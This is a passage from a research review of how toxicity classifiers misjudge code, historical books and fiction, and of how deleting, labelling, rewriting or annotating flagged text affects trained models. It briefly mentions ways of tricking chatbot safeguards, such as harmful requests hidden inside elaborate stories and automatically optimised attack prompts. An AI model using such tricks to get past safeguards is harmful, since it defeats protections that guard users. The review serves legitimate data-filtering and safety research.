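- **Meaningless identifiers.** Renaming every function and variable to something like "a1" or "b2" would leave mostly keywords and punctuation. A score that stayed high would have to come from the form of the code.

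The first change is especially informative for files that contain no insults. "Kill" and "stop" are equally inoffensive when they refer to a program, so any difference between the two scores is a classifier error.

None of the studies described here ran either experiment on code files, and no published version of either has turned up for Perspective or Detoxify. The audit by Minder and colleagues comes closest, but it covered only documents that SafeLM had flagged, so it can't show what scores harmless code generally gets.

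The labelling would be manageable. Rahman and colleagues needed about 16 hours to review 1,874 GitHub discussions, or about half a minute each. Code takes longer to read, but even at three minutes per extract, two people could each judge 1,000 extracts in 50 hours. Researchers would have to collect Perspective's scores before the service closes, but the human judgements could come later.

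## Whether novels and old books are toxic or misread

Unlike code, books have many scores well above 0.5, so slightly raised scores on harmless text can't be the whole explanation. A high-scoring passage could be modern fiction with real swearing, sex or violence, an old text with prejudice that was ordinary in its time, or harmless text that the classifier misread. Most of the direct evidence concerns old texts, which developers can share freely because the copyright has expired.

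### A modern classifier on old text

The French company PleIAs leads development of Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed training text that includes many books and newspapers from the 18th and 19th centuries. Arnett and colleagues tried existing toxicity classifiers on this material before filtering it. They name one, roberta_toxicity_classifier, a version of the language model RoBERTa trained to detect toxicity in modern web text.

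In the researchers' view, many of the passages with the highest scores weren't toxic. They published four examples:

| Passage | Score | Suggested cause |
|---|---|---|
| Account of a man killing his mother | 0.99 | words for violence, regardless of style or context |
| Food laws from the Bible | 0.99 | archaic wording |
| Inscriptions on French church bells | 0.97 | foreign language, capital letters, scanning errors |
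| Newspaper page with advice on managing workers, an advertisement for baking powder and news of a census | not given | single words such as "fear" and "army" |

In the first passage, a drunken man appears at his mother's door with a razor, cuts his own throat and then murders her. The passage includes a swear word and his threat to kill her. Arnett and colleagues defend it as literary writing that describes violence without promoting it. Even if they are right, the classifier may not have misread the passage, since it does contain a threat and a killing. Whether the classifier made an error depends on whether depicting violence counts as toxic.

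The biblical passage's score of 0.99 is a clearer error. The passage tells the Israelites not to cook a young goat in its mother's milk and not to eat animals that died naturally, though they may sell that meat to foreigners, because they themselves are a holy people. A classifier of web text is unlikely to have scored it so high for that reason, even if a strict reader could call it a claim of religious superiority.

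A classifier that gives a harmless passage a score of 0.99 is wrong with high confidence, whereas the Gopher paper's explanation for code would lead us to expect intermediate scores. If classifiers misread old books, they seem to do so differently from how they misread code, at least in the worst cases.

The examples don't show how common such errors are. Arnett and colleagues took them from the top of the range and don't report how many high-scoring passages they read or what share was harmless. Any classifier will produce a few absurd scores on a collection this large. NVIDIA's corpus suggests a rough limit on how common the errors are, because at most 11% of the samples from Project Gutenberg's pre-1919 books reached 0.5. Those scores came from Perspective, which may handle old prose better than the RoBERTa classifier does. But if archaic wording alone regularly produced scores near 1,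 the share would probably be much higher.

The researchers also didn't test the suggested causes separately. The bell inscriptions combine three of them, but rescoring the text in lower case would show how much the capitals matter. The Bible would allow a better test because it exists in many English translations. If the old wording scored 0.99 and a modern translation of the same verses scored 0.05, archaic language would be the cause. If both scored high, the cause would more likely be the content, such as the words "alien" and "stranger".

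Lists of banned words can also wrongly flag old text. In one set of historical newspapers, Arnett and colleagues found many uses of the word "bitch", and every one referred to a female dog or another animal.

### Scanning errors

Most old text enters a corpus through optical character recognition (OCR), software that converts a scanned page into text. It makes mistakes, especially on old print. *Measuring Intersectional Biases in Historical Documents* (Borenstein, Stańczak and colleagues, 2023) studied Caribbean newspapers from the 18th and 19th centuries. One common error was to read the long s, an old form of the letter, as the f it resembles. This error turns "same" into "fame" and "suck" into an obscenity. Other errors could hide toxic language, since a classifier may not recognise an insult with two wrong letters.

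Borenstein and colleagues measured how much of a word's meaning survives a misspelling. They trained word embeddings on the newspapers. These represent each word as a list of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar numbers. For each of 110 common misspellings, they checked whether the correct word was among the five words with the most similar numbers.

When the tokens were whole words, the correct word was among the nearest five for up to 64% of the misspellings. When the tokenizer could split words into fragments, as GPT-2's can, this was only 37% to 41%, even though about 94% of the misspellings were in its vocabulary. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) explains that a tokenizer gives each variant spelling a different ID number, so a model has to learn separately that the variants mean the same thing.

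The Caribbean study didn't test any toxicity classifiers, although Arnett and colleagues cite it as evidence that these classifiers do badly on historical text and that scanning errors make them less accurate. The study's embeddings also give a word the same numbers wherever it occurs, while RoBERTa uses the surrounding words and may recover some of the meaning lost to scanning errors. The study makes it plausible that scanning errors affect toxicity scores, but it doesn't show by how much or in which direction.

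Old usage can mislead software even when the spelling is correct. Borenstein and colleagues used a program to sort the people in the newspapers by sex, and many of its mistaken "female" labels seem to have been for ships, which writers traditionally called "she".

### Celadon, a classifier for historical text

Arnett and colleagues built their own classifier, Celadon, for Common Corpus. It rates each passage separately for five kinds of harm: bias based on race or origin, on gender or sexuality, on religion and on disability, plus violence and abuse. The ratings run from 0 to 3:

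- **0:** The text mentions stereotypes or violence objectively, or not at all.
- **1:** It implies a biased belief or hints at violence.
- **2:** It clearly expresses a biased belief, but not aggressively.
- **3:** It openly promotes hatred, the superiority of one group or violence.

This scale measures something different from a Perspective score. The instructions for labelling the training data were to judge the bias in a text and ignore vulgar language, so a courteous argument that one race is superior to another should get a 3 and a friendly conversation full of swearing should get a 0.

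To create the training data, the researchers took 2 million passages from 13 collections in nine languages and had the language model Llama 3.1 rate them. They trained Celadon on 640,808 of these passages, about half of which had at least one rating above 0. They then compared its ratings with Llama's on another 133,000 or so:

| Kind of harm | Accuracy | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Race or origin | 0.951 | 0.734 |
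| Gender or sexuality | 0.955 | 0.714 |
| Religion | 0.931 | 0.729 |
| Disability | 0.985 | 0.697 |
| Violence and abuse | 0.799 | 0.745 |

Most of the ratings are 0, so a program that always answered 0 would be 92% accurate on race and origin. Weighted accuracy corrects for this by giving each of the four ratings equal importance. Let $n_k$ be the number of passages that Llama rated $k$, and let $c_k$ be the number of those that Celadon also rated $k$. Then

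$$\text{weighted accuracy} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=0}^{3}\frac{c_k}{n_k}.$$

For race and origin, Celadon agreed with Llama on 97.7% of the texts Llama scored 0, 62.3% of those it scored 1, 69.6% of those it scored 2 and 64.0% of those it scored 3. The average of these four figures is 73.4%. A program that always answered 0 would average 25%.

Some of Celadon's errors are large. Llama gave 2,565 passages a 3 for race or origin, the score for the most openly racist text, and Celadon gave 544 of them (21%) a 0, meaning no racial bias. Celadon gave a 3 to only 334 of the 122,620 passages that Llama rated 0, but because harmless passages are so common, those 334 made up 15% of all the passages that Celadon rated 3.

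### How far to trust the labels

All of these figures measure Celadon's agreement with Llama, and it is unclear how well Llama agrees with people. The researchers had people rate only about 15 newspaper passages, which they used to refine the instructions and choose between three language models. They chose Llama because GPT-3.5 tended to rate too low, while Claude 3 Haiku tended to rate too high and refused most often.

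The paper compares Llama's ratings with human ratings in detail for only two passages, with six ratings each because race and origin were still separate at that stage. Llama matched the human rating in nine of the 12 cases, but both ratings were 0 in eight of those. In the four cases where either rating was above 0, they agreed only once.

The human ratings also have problems. One passage describes a fight in a grocery shop in which a man knocks out two others with a hammer. Its human rating for violence is 0, with a note that the text contains nothing violent. Llama's rating of 2 seems more accurate. The same passage has a human rating of 0 for origin in one part of the paper and 2 in another. Three other passages have a note about an offensive term for Chinese people, but the term doesn't appear in those passages.

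Llama was instructed to look for text that promotes violence or describes it uncritically, but Arnett and colleagues report that it was very sensitive to any description of violence, as were the other models they tried. They had criticised existing classifiers for a similar weakness. In Celadon's training data, 36% of the passages had a violence rating above 0, compared with 2% to 12% for each of the other four kinds of harm. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) found similar errors in other models, which sometimes applied broad ideas of what is unsafe instead of the specific criterion they were given. Celadon has probably learned this oversensitivity from Llama, so a raised violence rating may only mean that someone in the passage gets hurt.

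Some of Llama's explanations show that it misread the text. It gave one article a 3 for religious discrimination partly because the article called non-Mormons "Gentile", which was the ordinary Mormon word for them. Another article demanded that the state free women from convents and warned readers never to trust a priest. Llama gave it a 3 for gender bias because the article assumed the women wanted to marry and described them as if they were in prison. The article is more obviously prejudiced against Catholics.

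Some of the text that Llama labelled isn't old. Arnett and colleagues present their examples of 3s as passages from historical American newspapers, but one describes a terrorist who was "radicalized online" and recruits on social media, and another contains a chatbot's refusal, beginning "I can't fulfill that request". The most likely source of this text is OCRonos, the program that PleIAs used to correct scanning errors. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes OCRonos as a version of Llama 3 that may rewrite badly damaged text instead of just correcting it. If OCRonos was the source, Celadon learned partly from passages that a language model had invented, and there is no published estimate of how many.

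Better instructions might not have fixed the labels. Arnett and colleagues found that giving the models worked examples made their ratings too high. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports a similar problem with social media posts. People flagged 2.4% of a random set, while Google's Gemma 3 flagged 28% or 55%, depending on the kind of examples it received. Gemini 3.5, a stronger model, flagged less than 6% in every version of the test. The Llama model that produced Celadon's labels had only 8 billion parameters and dates from 2024, so relabelling the same passages with a current model might improve the labels considerably.

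The project is good evidence that a classifier built for web text can make serious mistakes on old text. The evidence that Celadon makes fewer is much weaker, because the researchers never compared the two classifiers on the same human-labelled passages.

Two large collections of old books could have provided more evidence, but neither has published toxicity rates. Langlais and colleagues used Celadon to filter Common Corpus but don't report how much text it flagged. In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) released 983,004 public-domain volumes from a Harvard library collection in which about 60% of the volumes date from 1820 to 1920. They analysed the books' languages, topics and scanning quality. They give a general warning about racism, sexism and colonial attitudes, and they left the text in its original form.

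### Modern fiction

Celadon is of little use for judging modern novels because it doesn't rate swearing or consensual sex. The best evidence for these books is still Bandy and Vincent's count of offensive words in BookCorpus, which suggests that many of the high scores for self-published fiction reflect the books' actual content.

No published study seems to have run a toxicity or safety classifier on passages from novels and had readers check the results. Some recent work on related kinds of text suggests what such a study might find.

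*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) used Detoxify to score text that language models had written. One passage that reads like a scene from a thriller, in which a character swears repeatedly about a murder being streamed live, scored 0.9956. The paper reports that Detoxify gives a wide range of toxic texts almost identical scores at the top of the scale. A developer therefore can't separate a foul-mouthed character from a real threat just by raising the threshold.

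Fiction can also cause a classifier to miss harmful text. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a classifier for requests to chatbots. Most of its real false positives came from trigger words in harmless contexts. Its main weakness in detecting harmful requests was attempts to trick a chatbot, including requests hidden inside elaborate stories. The equivalent in a novel would be a character calmly and politely explaining something dangerous, although toxicity classifiers aren't designed to detect that.

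Large language models have learned something about books' reputations, which a classifier given only a short extract can't take into account, but this knowledge can also introduce errors. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) examined what Claude and GPT-4o wrote about restricted books. The models mentioned sexual content in 87.5% of their responses, although only about 60% to 70% of the books contained any. They tended to treat violence in classics such as *War and Peace* as historically instructive. A model like this might rate a battle scene in Tolstoy as acceptable but flag a similar one in a book with a worse reputation.

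Human readers wouldn't be a perfect standard either. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports agreement scores for its researchers' labels on conversations in which people had asked chatbots for stories. The score was 0.90 on whether a request was for fiction but only 0.80 on whether it was explicit, which the paper calls one of the harder and more subjective categories.

Software can recognise fiction much more easily than it can judge it. In *The Detection and Understanding of Fictional Discourse* (2024), the classifiers' F-scores ranged from 0.89 for historical fiction to 0.99 for folk tales and fan fiction. A developer could therefore tell fairly reliably whether a passage with a high toxicity score comes from a story. That would help identify depictions, but it wouldn't show whether the author endorses what the characters do.

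### Prejudice in polite language

So far, the errors have mostly been scores that are too high. Old books may also contain a lot of prejudice that scores too low, because many of their writers expressed it politely. One newspaper article in the human-labelled set discusses the Osage, a Native American people, in the tone of a society column. It describes their social elite as "diluted with Indian blood" and calls them a vanishing race. The human raters gave it a 3 for race, although it contains no insults, threats or swearing. Another article, which Llama gave a 3 for gender bias, praises women at length and concludes that nature made them to depend on men.

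No Perspective scores have been published for these articles, but modern classifiers do miss prejudice expressed without offensive words. In one example from *Safety-Flag* (2026), the language model OLMo 2 passed a statement that excluded a group of people without using a slur. In the same tests, two dedicated safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, missed 34.5% and 50.2% of the harmful texts. Those texts were modern, and a classifier might well miss more prejudice when it is written in the language of 1890.

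Three of the passages show how little a score reveals about what is wrong with a text:

| Passage | Score | Offensive wording | Promotes prejudice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thriller scene about a murder | 0.9956 (Detoxify) | yes | no |
| Biblical food laws | 0.99 (RoBERTa classifier) | no | arguably not |
| Article about the Osage | none published, possibly low | no | yes |

The first two have almost the same score, although one is full of swearing and the other is about food. They come from different classifiers, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but a developer who saw only the scores would have no reason to treat the passages differently. The developer might not notice the third at all.

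Suppose, as an invented example, that 300 passages in a collection of 10,000 from old newspapers promote prejudice. Most do so politely, so a classifier flags only 20% of them, or 60. It also flags 2% of the other 9,700, or 194, because of scanning errors, archaic words or reports of crimes. Deleting everything it flagged would remove more than three times as many unprejudiced passages as prejudiced ones and leave 240 of the 300 prejudiced passages in the collection.

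The real rates could be much better or worse than these. To estimate them, people would have to judge low-scoring passages as well as high-scoring ones, because politely worded prejudice would mostly score low. They would also need to record separately whether a passage is explicit, whether it promotes prejudice and whether scanning has damaged it. The 2 million passages that Arnett and colleagues published would be a convenient source of old text, once someone had removed the ones that a language model wrote. Modern novels would need a separate sample.

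## What happens to a model when high-scoring text is removed

A developer who knows that a classifier makes mistakes must still decide whether to delete the text it flags, leave it in, or keep it with a label or comment that identifies it for the model. Researchers have trained models in all three ways, with partly conflicting results. The studies differ in how the researchers chose the text, whether they replaced what they deleted, and how they tested the finished models.

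### Deleting the flagged text

Prabhumoye and colleagues ran the best-controlled test of deletion. They removed every 2,000-token sample that scored 0.5 or higher from NVIDIA's corpus, 4.14% of the total, and added the same number of lower-scoring samples so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained on equal amounts of text. They ran the test with two model sizes, 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and two amounts of training.

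They then had each model continue about 100,000 openings from *RealToxicityPrompts*, 25 times each, and scored the continuations with Perspective. Filtering reduced the share of openings that led to at least one toxic continuation (the *toxicity probability*) by 17% on average, and the average score of the worst continuation by 8%. For a larger model, with 8.3 billion parameters, the reductions were 19.6% and 8%. Longpre and colleagues, who filtered C4, also found that their most heavily filtered models generated the least toxic text.

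A 17% reduction is modest for a filter that removed every sample Perspective had scored as toxic. One likely reason is that each score covers around 1,500 words, so a sample that scores 0.3 can still contain several insults.

Perspective also scored the finished models' output, as in Longpre and colleagues' experiment that left out books, so its errors on fiction could exaggerate the benefit of filtering. The effect is probably small, since the scored continuations were at most 20 tokens long. Errors on code could hardly have mattered, because the filter removed under 1% of the GitHub samples. Prabhumoye and colleagues also cite a correlation of 0.97 between Perspective's scores and human ratings of model-generated text.

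### What deletion costs

Longpre and colleagues removed the highest-scoring documents from C4 at five thresholds and trained a model on the remaining text each time. They also trained a model after removing the lowest-scoring documents instead. They then trained every model to answer questions and tested it on a range of question-answering datasets. The table gives the percentage change in performance relative to a model trained on all of C4, on average and for three types of question.

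| Documents removed | Data kept | Average | Wikipedia | Biomedical | Books |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 | −1.0 | −0.5 | +0.2 |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 | −2.2 | −3.0 | −0.6 |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 | −2.1 | −2.9 | +0.1 |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 | −4.2 | −3.3 | −0.9 |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 | −3.8 | −2.5 | −1.4 |
| Below 0.06 | 92% | +1.7 | +0.4 | +0.7 | +3.8 |

Stricter filters lowered performance more on average, while the most lenient one didn't lower it. Performance on biomedical questions fell as soon as the filter removed 5% of the data, perhaps because Perspective gives high toxicity scores to medical pages about sex and the body. But each threshold had only one training run, so a difference like this may be due to chance.

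Longpre and colleagues caution that the models may have done worse because they had less training data. Losing data doesn't always hurt, since a quality filter that kept 73% of C4 raised the average by 1.2%. However, low-quality pages probably help a model less than typical pages do, so this comparison doesn't show whether the smaller dataset caused the drop. Training a model on a random 76% of C4 would settle that question.

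The NVIDIA results suggest that replacing the removed text matters a great deal. Filtering with replacement improved average accuracy on five ordinary language tasks by less than 1%. Prabhumoye and colleagues also trained one model after deleting whole documents that scored above 0.5, or 2.5% of all documents, without replacing them. Its accuracy on the same tasks fell by 1%, and its toxicity probability fell by 4.6%, compared with 16% for a model of the same size trained with replacement. The two filters worked on different units of text, so replacement may not explain the whole gap.

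C4 contains only web pages, so these losses in performance may not apply to a corpus that also contains books. Books in the Pile had a mean toxicity score of about 0.5, and a filter with that threshold would probably delete a large share of them. Leaving out all books, which make up 6.9% of the Pile, lowered question-answering scores by 2.7%, as much as deleting 39% of C4 did. The baselines differ, but the results suggest that wrongly deleting a book harms a model much more than wrongly deleting the same amount of web text. Web pages are also easier to replace than books. If many of the high scores for novels are errors, filtering a mixed corpus would harm performance more than the C4 experiment suggests and remove a smaller amount of toxic language.

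### Whether a filtered model can still recognise harm

A model that has never seen abuse might be bad at detecting it, and so less useful for moderation. Longpre and colleagues found that filtering toxic text out of C4 did make models worse at identifying it. On every test set, the best model was the one they trained after removing the *least* toxic documents.

In four tests, NVIDIA's models had to judge whether a statement was offensive, intentionally insulting, lewd or aimed at a group. Filtering the training data and replacing the removed text improved the results by 2.5% on average. Prabhumoye and colleagues point out that a model trained without toxic samples would assign toxic sentences a lower probability, which may make them easier to pick out. But the model trained without replacing the removed text did 8% worse.

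Longpre's group trained each model further on labelled statements before testing recognition, while NVIDIA's put 32 examples in the prompt without further training. The gain from filtering in NVIDIA's tests was also unstable, rising to 11.5% for the 8.3-billion-parameter model. So filtering can harm recognition, but it doesn't always. If a filter deleted mostly false positives, recognition should change little, because most of the real abuse would still be in the training data.

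In the newer *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested how often models comply with harmful requests. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on text that a safety classifier had rated from 0 (safe) to 5. They gave every model the same safety training, then trained it further on school mathematics problems, because even harmless extra training can weaken a model's refusals. After that, a model trained only on text rated 0 complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for a model trained on unfiltered text.

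Maini and colleagues think the stricter model did worse because it had never learned how to respond to unsafe material. That is plausible, but the filtering also removed a lot of harmless text. Their classifier takes the higher of two automatic ratings to miss as little harm as possible, which increases false alarms. Minder and colleagues report that SafeLM, the released version of this classifier, rated about 23% of documents in the Dolma 3 corpus above 0. If the classifier overrates some sources more than others, a model trained only on text rated 0 has gaps in its general knowledge as well as in its knowledge of harm.

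### Leaving the text in

DeepMind did not filter Gopher's training data by toxicity score because, according to Rae and colleagues, models need to learn about harmful language to recognise it, and toxicity filters can disadvantage marginalised groups. A developer who follows this reasoning has to deal with toxic output after pretraining, which Longpre and colleagues also recommend.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether toxic training data makes it easier to reduce a model's toxicity after pretraining. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language. They raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of 5%, which increased the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and trained two models at each step.

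Their reasoning concerns how a model stores concepts. Each concept corresponds to a direction in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. If $v_i$ is a vector of length 1 that points in the direction of concept $i$, the researchers define the concept's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other:

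$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|.$$

Changing a concept with an entanglement of 0 affects no other concept, while changing one with an entanglement near 1 changes some other concept almost as much. In a tiny model that represented 12 features in four dimensions, features that were rare in the training data were the most entangled, and adding more examples reduced their entanglement. Toxicity is rare in filtered data, so pushing a model trained on that data away from toxicity might damage unrelated abilities.

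Results from the real models fit this idea. Simple classifiers trained to detect toxic statements from Olmo-1B's activations were about one percentage point more accurate on average for the model trained with 25% 4chan data than for the one trained with none. More parts of the model with 4chan data also produced especially accurate classifiers.

Li and colleagues then tried *steering*, which shifts the model's activations away from the toxic direction as it writes. Perspective rated the output from 0 to 100 on 3,000 prompts from Toxigen, which include hostile statements about minorities, and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts. The last column shows the model's loss on ordinary web text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token.

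| Training data | Steering | Toxigen | *RealToxicityPrompts* | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| C4 only | weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan | weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| C4 only | strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan data made the output considerably more toxic. With weak steering, the model trained with 4chan data was the less toxic one, and its loss barely rose. Its advantage was less clear with stronger steering. At a loss of about 2.85, it did much better on Toxigen but slightly worse on *RealToxicityPrompts*. Its lowest toxicity ratings came with a loss of 3.23 instead of 2.62, which means that it gave the correct next token only a little over half as much probability, on geometric average.

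The benefit also appeared with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. After DPO, the model trained only on C4 scored 29.7 for toxicity on *RealToxicityPrompts*, compared with 13.0 for the model trained with 10% 4chan data. After ordinary fine-tuning on example conversations, the difference was only about two points. Shares of 4chan data well above 10% generally gave less benefit, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right amount by experiment.

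Under strong steering, attacks with automatically optimised prompts succeeded on 38.5% of 200 prompts for the model trained with 4chan data and 46% for the model trained without it. The difference is 15 prompts, which could easily be chance.

Li and colleagues chose the toxic text by its source, so Perspective's errors could not affect which text these models trained on. The experiment is therefore a good test of how real abuse affects a model, but a poor guide to the effects of filtering by score. A score filter also removes murder scenes from novels and perhaps food laws from the Bible, and there is no reason to think keeping those would give a model a clearer concept of toxicity. C4 was not completely clean either, since Mendu and colleagues found that about 2% of its pages promoted some kind of harm. The result is an argument for keeping some openly abusive text, whether or not the classifier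 is right about books or code.

### Labelling or rewriting the text

Prabhumoye and colleagues instead kept every sample and labelled the toxic ones for the model. They put a sentence such as "This is a toxic post" in front of 90% of the samples that scored 0.5 or higher. They labelled 90% of the samples below 0.1 as non-toxic in the same way, and left those between 0.1 and 0.5, about 61% of the corpus, unchanged. The other 10% of each group stayed unlabelled so that the model would also learn from ordinary text.

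When the researchers put the non-toxic label before each test prompt, the toxicity probability was 61% lower than for a model trained without labels. Without the label, it was only about 7% lower, a smaller reduction than the 17% from filtering. Labelling therefore works mainly when someone adds the label to the prompt. Prabhumoye and colleagues warn that adding the toxic label instead would make the model produce toxic text.

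Simple labels also worked best. In a variant that gave the toxicity as a number, using two values (0.1 and 0.5) reduced the toxicity probability by 36% in the smallest model. Giving each sample's score to two decimal places reduced it by only 7%.

In a later comparison by Li and colleagues, the sentence labels cut the toxicity rating from 41.4 to 19.0 on Toxigen but only from 31.2 to 30.1 on RealToxicityPrompts. The two groups used different models, training data and measures of toxicity, so the 61% reduction may not hold in other settings.

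A classifier that errs more on some sources would do less damage when used to label text than when used to delete it, because no text is lost. Harmless code that scores 0.15 or 0.2 would get no label. Books are a bigger problem. If many samples from novels carry the toxic label and most Wikipedia samples carry the non-toxic one, a model could learn that "non-toxic" partly means "written like an encyclopaedia". A user who asked for a non-toxic story might then get one in stiff prose. In the researchers' tests, adding the label didn't harm a task in which the model turns structured data into sentences, but that task wouldn't show whether the model had become worse at writing fiction.

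Maini and colleagues went further and rewrote harmful text. For example, a web page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. They added this material to the training data in steps and measured compliance with harmful requests after each one:

| Training data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All text, unfiltered | 38.8% |
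| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten versions of text rated 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals based on text rated 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| Plus lessons on why such requests are harmful | 20.0% |

The full method also inserts a warning tag at random points in unsafe text. While the model writes, a search procedure discards the possible continuations most likely to lead to that tag. The full method reduced the rate to 8.4%. When the researchers introduced the tag only in the later fine-tuning stage, the rate was about 30%, so the timing seems to matter. These rates don't measure rude language, so a model that swears constantly could still do well on them.

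Minder and colleagues left harmful documents unchanged and added a short first-person reflection to each one. They used SafeLM to find documents rated 3 or higher, which made up 5.5% of their 500 billion training tokens. Another language model wrote the reflections, based on a written set of values. The researchers also added reflections to an equal amount of randomly chosen benign text, so that the model wouldn't associate reflections only with harm. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training data.

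One study compared 3-billion-parameter models trained with reflections, on untouched data, and on data with the flagged documents effectively removed. All the models then went through the same fine-tuning. The models trained with reflections resisted attempts to elicit harmful answers better than either of the others. When reflections appeared throughout pretraining, the model chose the answer that matched the written values 66.7% of the time, compared with 55.2% for the model trained on untouched data. It also chose the risky option in moral dilemmas 18 percentage points less often. Filtering produced no such improvement in the dilemmas.

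A smaller version of the experiment suggests that the flagged documents themselves were useful. When the researchers kept the reflections but did not train the model to predict the harmful documents around them, it scored about as well on the written values as a model without reflections. But all the scores in that version were low, with a best of 37% on a test where guessing gives 25%.

False positives matter little for the reflection method, since half of the annotated text was supposed to be harmless. They matter more for the filtered model, because the audit of SafeLM suggests that many of the documents removed from its training data were milder than their ratings implied. The filtered model's poor results are therefore weak evidence against removing text that really is harmful. Harmful documents that the classifier rated below 3 are a problem for both approaches, since a filter keeps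 them and the reflection method adds reflections to them only by chance.

### Which sentences and people the filters remove

Most of the deletion experiments used Perspective, and their results may not apply to other filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to sentences and documents from Common Crawl that mention a real person. They used five samples of about 103,000 English documents each. Three of the filters were toxicity classifiers:

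- Perspective, with a threshold of 0.8, flagged 459 sentences.
- profanity-check, an open classifier, flagged 2,155.
- A classifier built with the FastText library and trained on Jigsaw's data flagged 2,649.

Profanity-check flagged 90% of the sentences that Perspective flagged, and the FastText classifier flagged 77%. But profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged, so two developers filtering with these two open tools would each delete many sentences that the other kept.

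Word lists also differed in what they matched. The list used to clean C4 mostly matched sexual words. A list of hate-speech terms mostly matched words such as "slave" and "blacks", and one of its five most frequent matches was the phrase "married to". A filter that deletes sentences containing those words would remove an especially large amount of text from history books.

Two further filters selected text by its similarity to a trusted source, which developers often use as a sign of quality. The filter based on Wikipedia removed 15% of the text but kept over 90% of the sentences that the word lists or classifiers had flagged. The filter based on web pages linked from Reddit removed 45% of the text and kept 69% of the flagged sentences. Both therefore raised the proportion of flagged text in the remaining data. This fits the finding by Longpre and colleagues that quality filtering made models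 generate more toxic text.

Stranisci and Hardmeier also counted whose names the filters removed. They matched about 128,000 mentions per sample to a database of people and grouped them by the person's gender and origin. "Post-colonial" here covers people from formerly colonised countries and some ethnic minorities in Western countries. The table shows the percentage of mentions each filter removed.

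| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 4.2 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Hate-speech word list | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Perspective | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| FastText classifier | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| profanity-check | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 12.7 | 15.1 | 11.2 | 17.2 |
| Similarity to pages linked from Reddit | 33.1 | 44.6 | 33.4 | 42.6 |

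Every word list and toxicity classifier removed the largest percentage of mentions from one of the two groups of women, while the similarity filters removed more mentions of men. The gap for Perspective is negligible, since the difference between removing 0.13% and 0.11% of Western women's mentions is about four mentions per sample. The two open classifiers removed women's names two to four times as often as men's.

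Developers may want some of these deletions. The most common occupation among the Western women whose names disappeared was pornographic actor, which wasn't among the five most common for Western women in the data. But if the remaining sentences about a group are unrepresentative, a model trained on them will learn a distorted picture of that group.

The count covers only people prominent enough to be in the database, and it measures whom a text is about, not who wrote it. Prabhumoye and colleagues cite an earlier analysis which found that filtering with Perspective could reduce the amount of text by African American authors. They also cite work showing that filtering and other methods of reducing toxicity make models less useful for language that marginalised groups use. These findings support the second of Rae and colleagues' reasons for not filtering Gopher's data, and they are another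 example of a classifier making more errors on some kinds of text than on others.

Developers rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to check for such effects. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that recent ones tend to describe filters only in general terms, if at all. They single out the report on the Dolma corpus, whose developers tested their toxicity classifier on different dialects of English.

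## How to filter a corpus when the classifier is less reliable on some sources

A single threshold would suit every source if a score meant the same thing in all of them. Let $p$ be the probability that a text is toxic, $K$ the damage from keeping a toxic text and $L$ the damage from losing a harmless one. Deleting the text is worthwhile when $pK > (1-p)L$, or

$$p > \frac{L}{K+L}.$$

A developer who thinks that keeping a toxic text is four times as bad as losing a harmless one should delete any text whose probability of being toxic is above 0.2. If the classifier were calibrated on every source, the developer could use a score of 0.2 as the threshold for web pages, novels and code. But a program that scores 0.2 is probably much less likely to be toxic than a forum post with the same score, so this threshold is much too strict for programs.

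Losing a harmless text also does more damage for some sources than for others. A web page is easy to replace, but Arnett and colleagues point out that digitised historical text is scarce, and an unsuitable filter could remove a lot of it.

### How much harmless text a filter deletes

The table applies the earlier precision formula to 100,000 texts and a classifier that catches 90% of the toxic ones. The rates are invented.

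| Base rate | False-positive rate | Toxic texts deleted | Harmless texts deleted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 4,500 | 950 | 83% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 90 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 90 | 9,990 | 0.9% |

The first row could be a web forum and the others a collection of technical manuals. The filter in the second row deletes only 1% of the manuals, even though its precision is only 8%. Losses become serious when the classifier also wrongly flags more of the harmless texts. In the last row, the filter deletes a tenth of the collection and removes 111 harmless texts for every toxic one.

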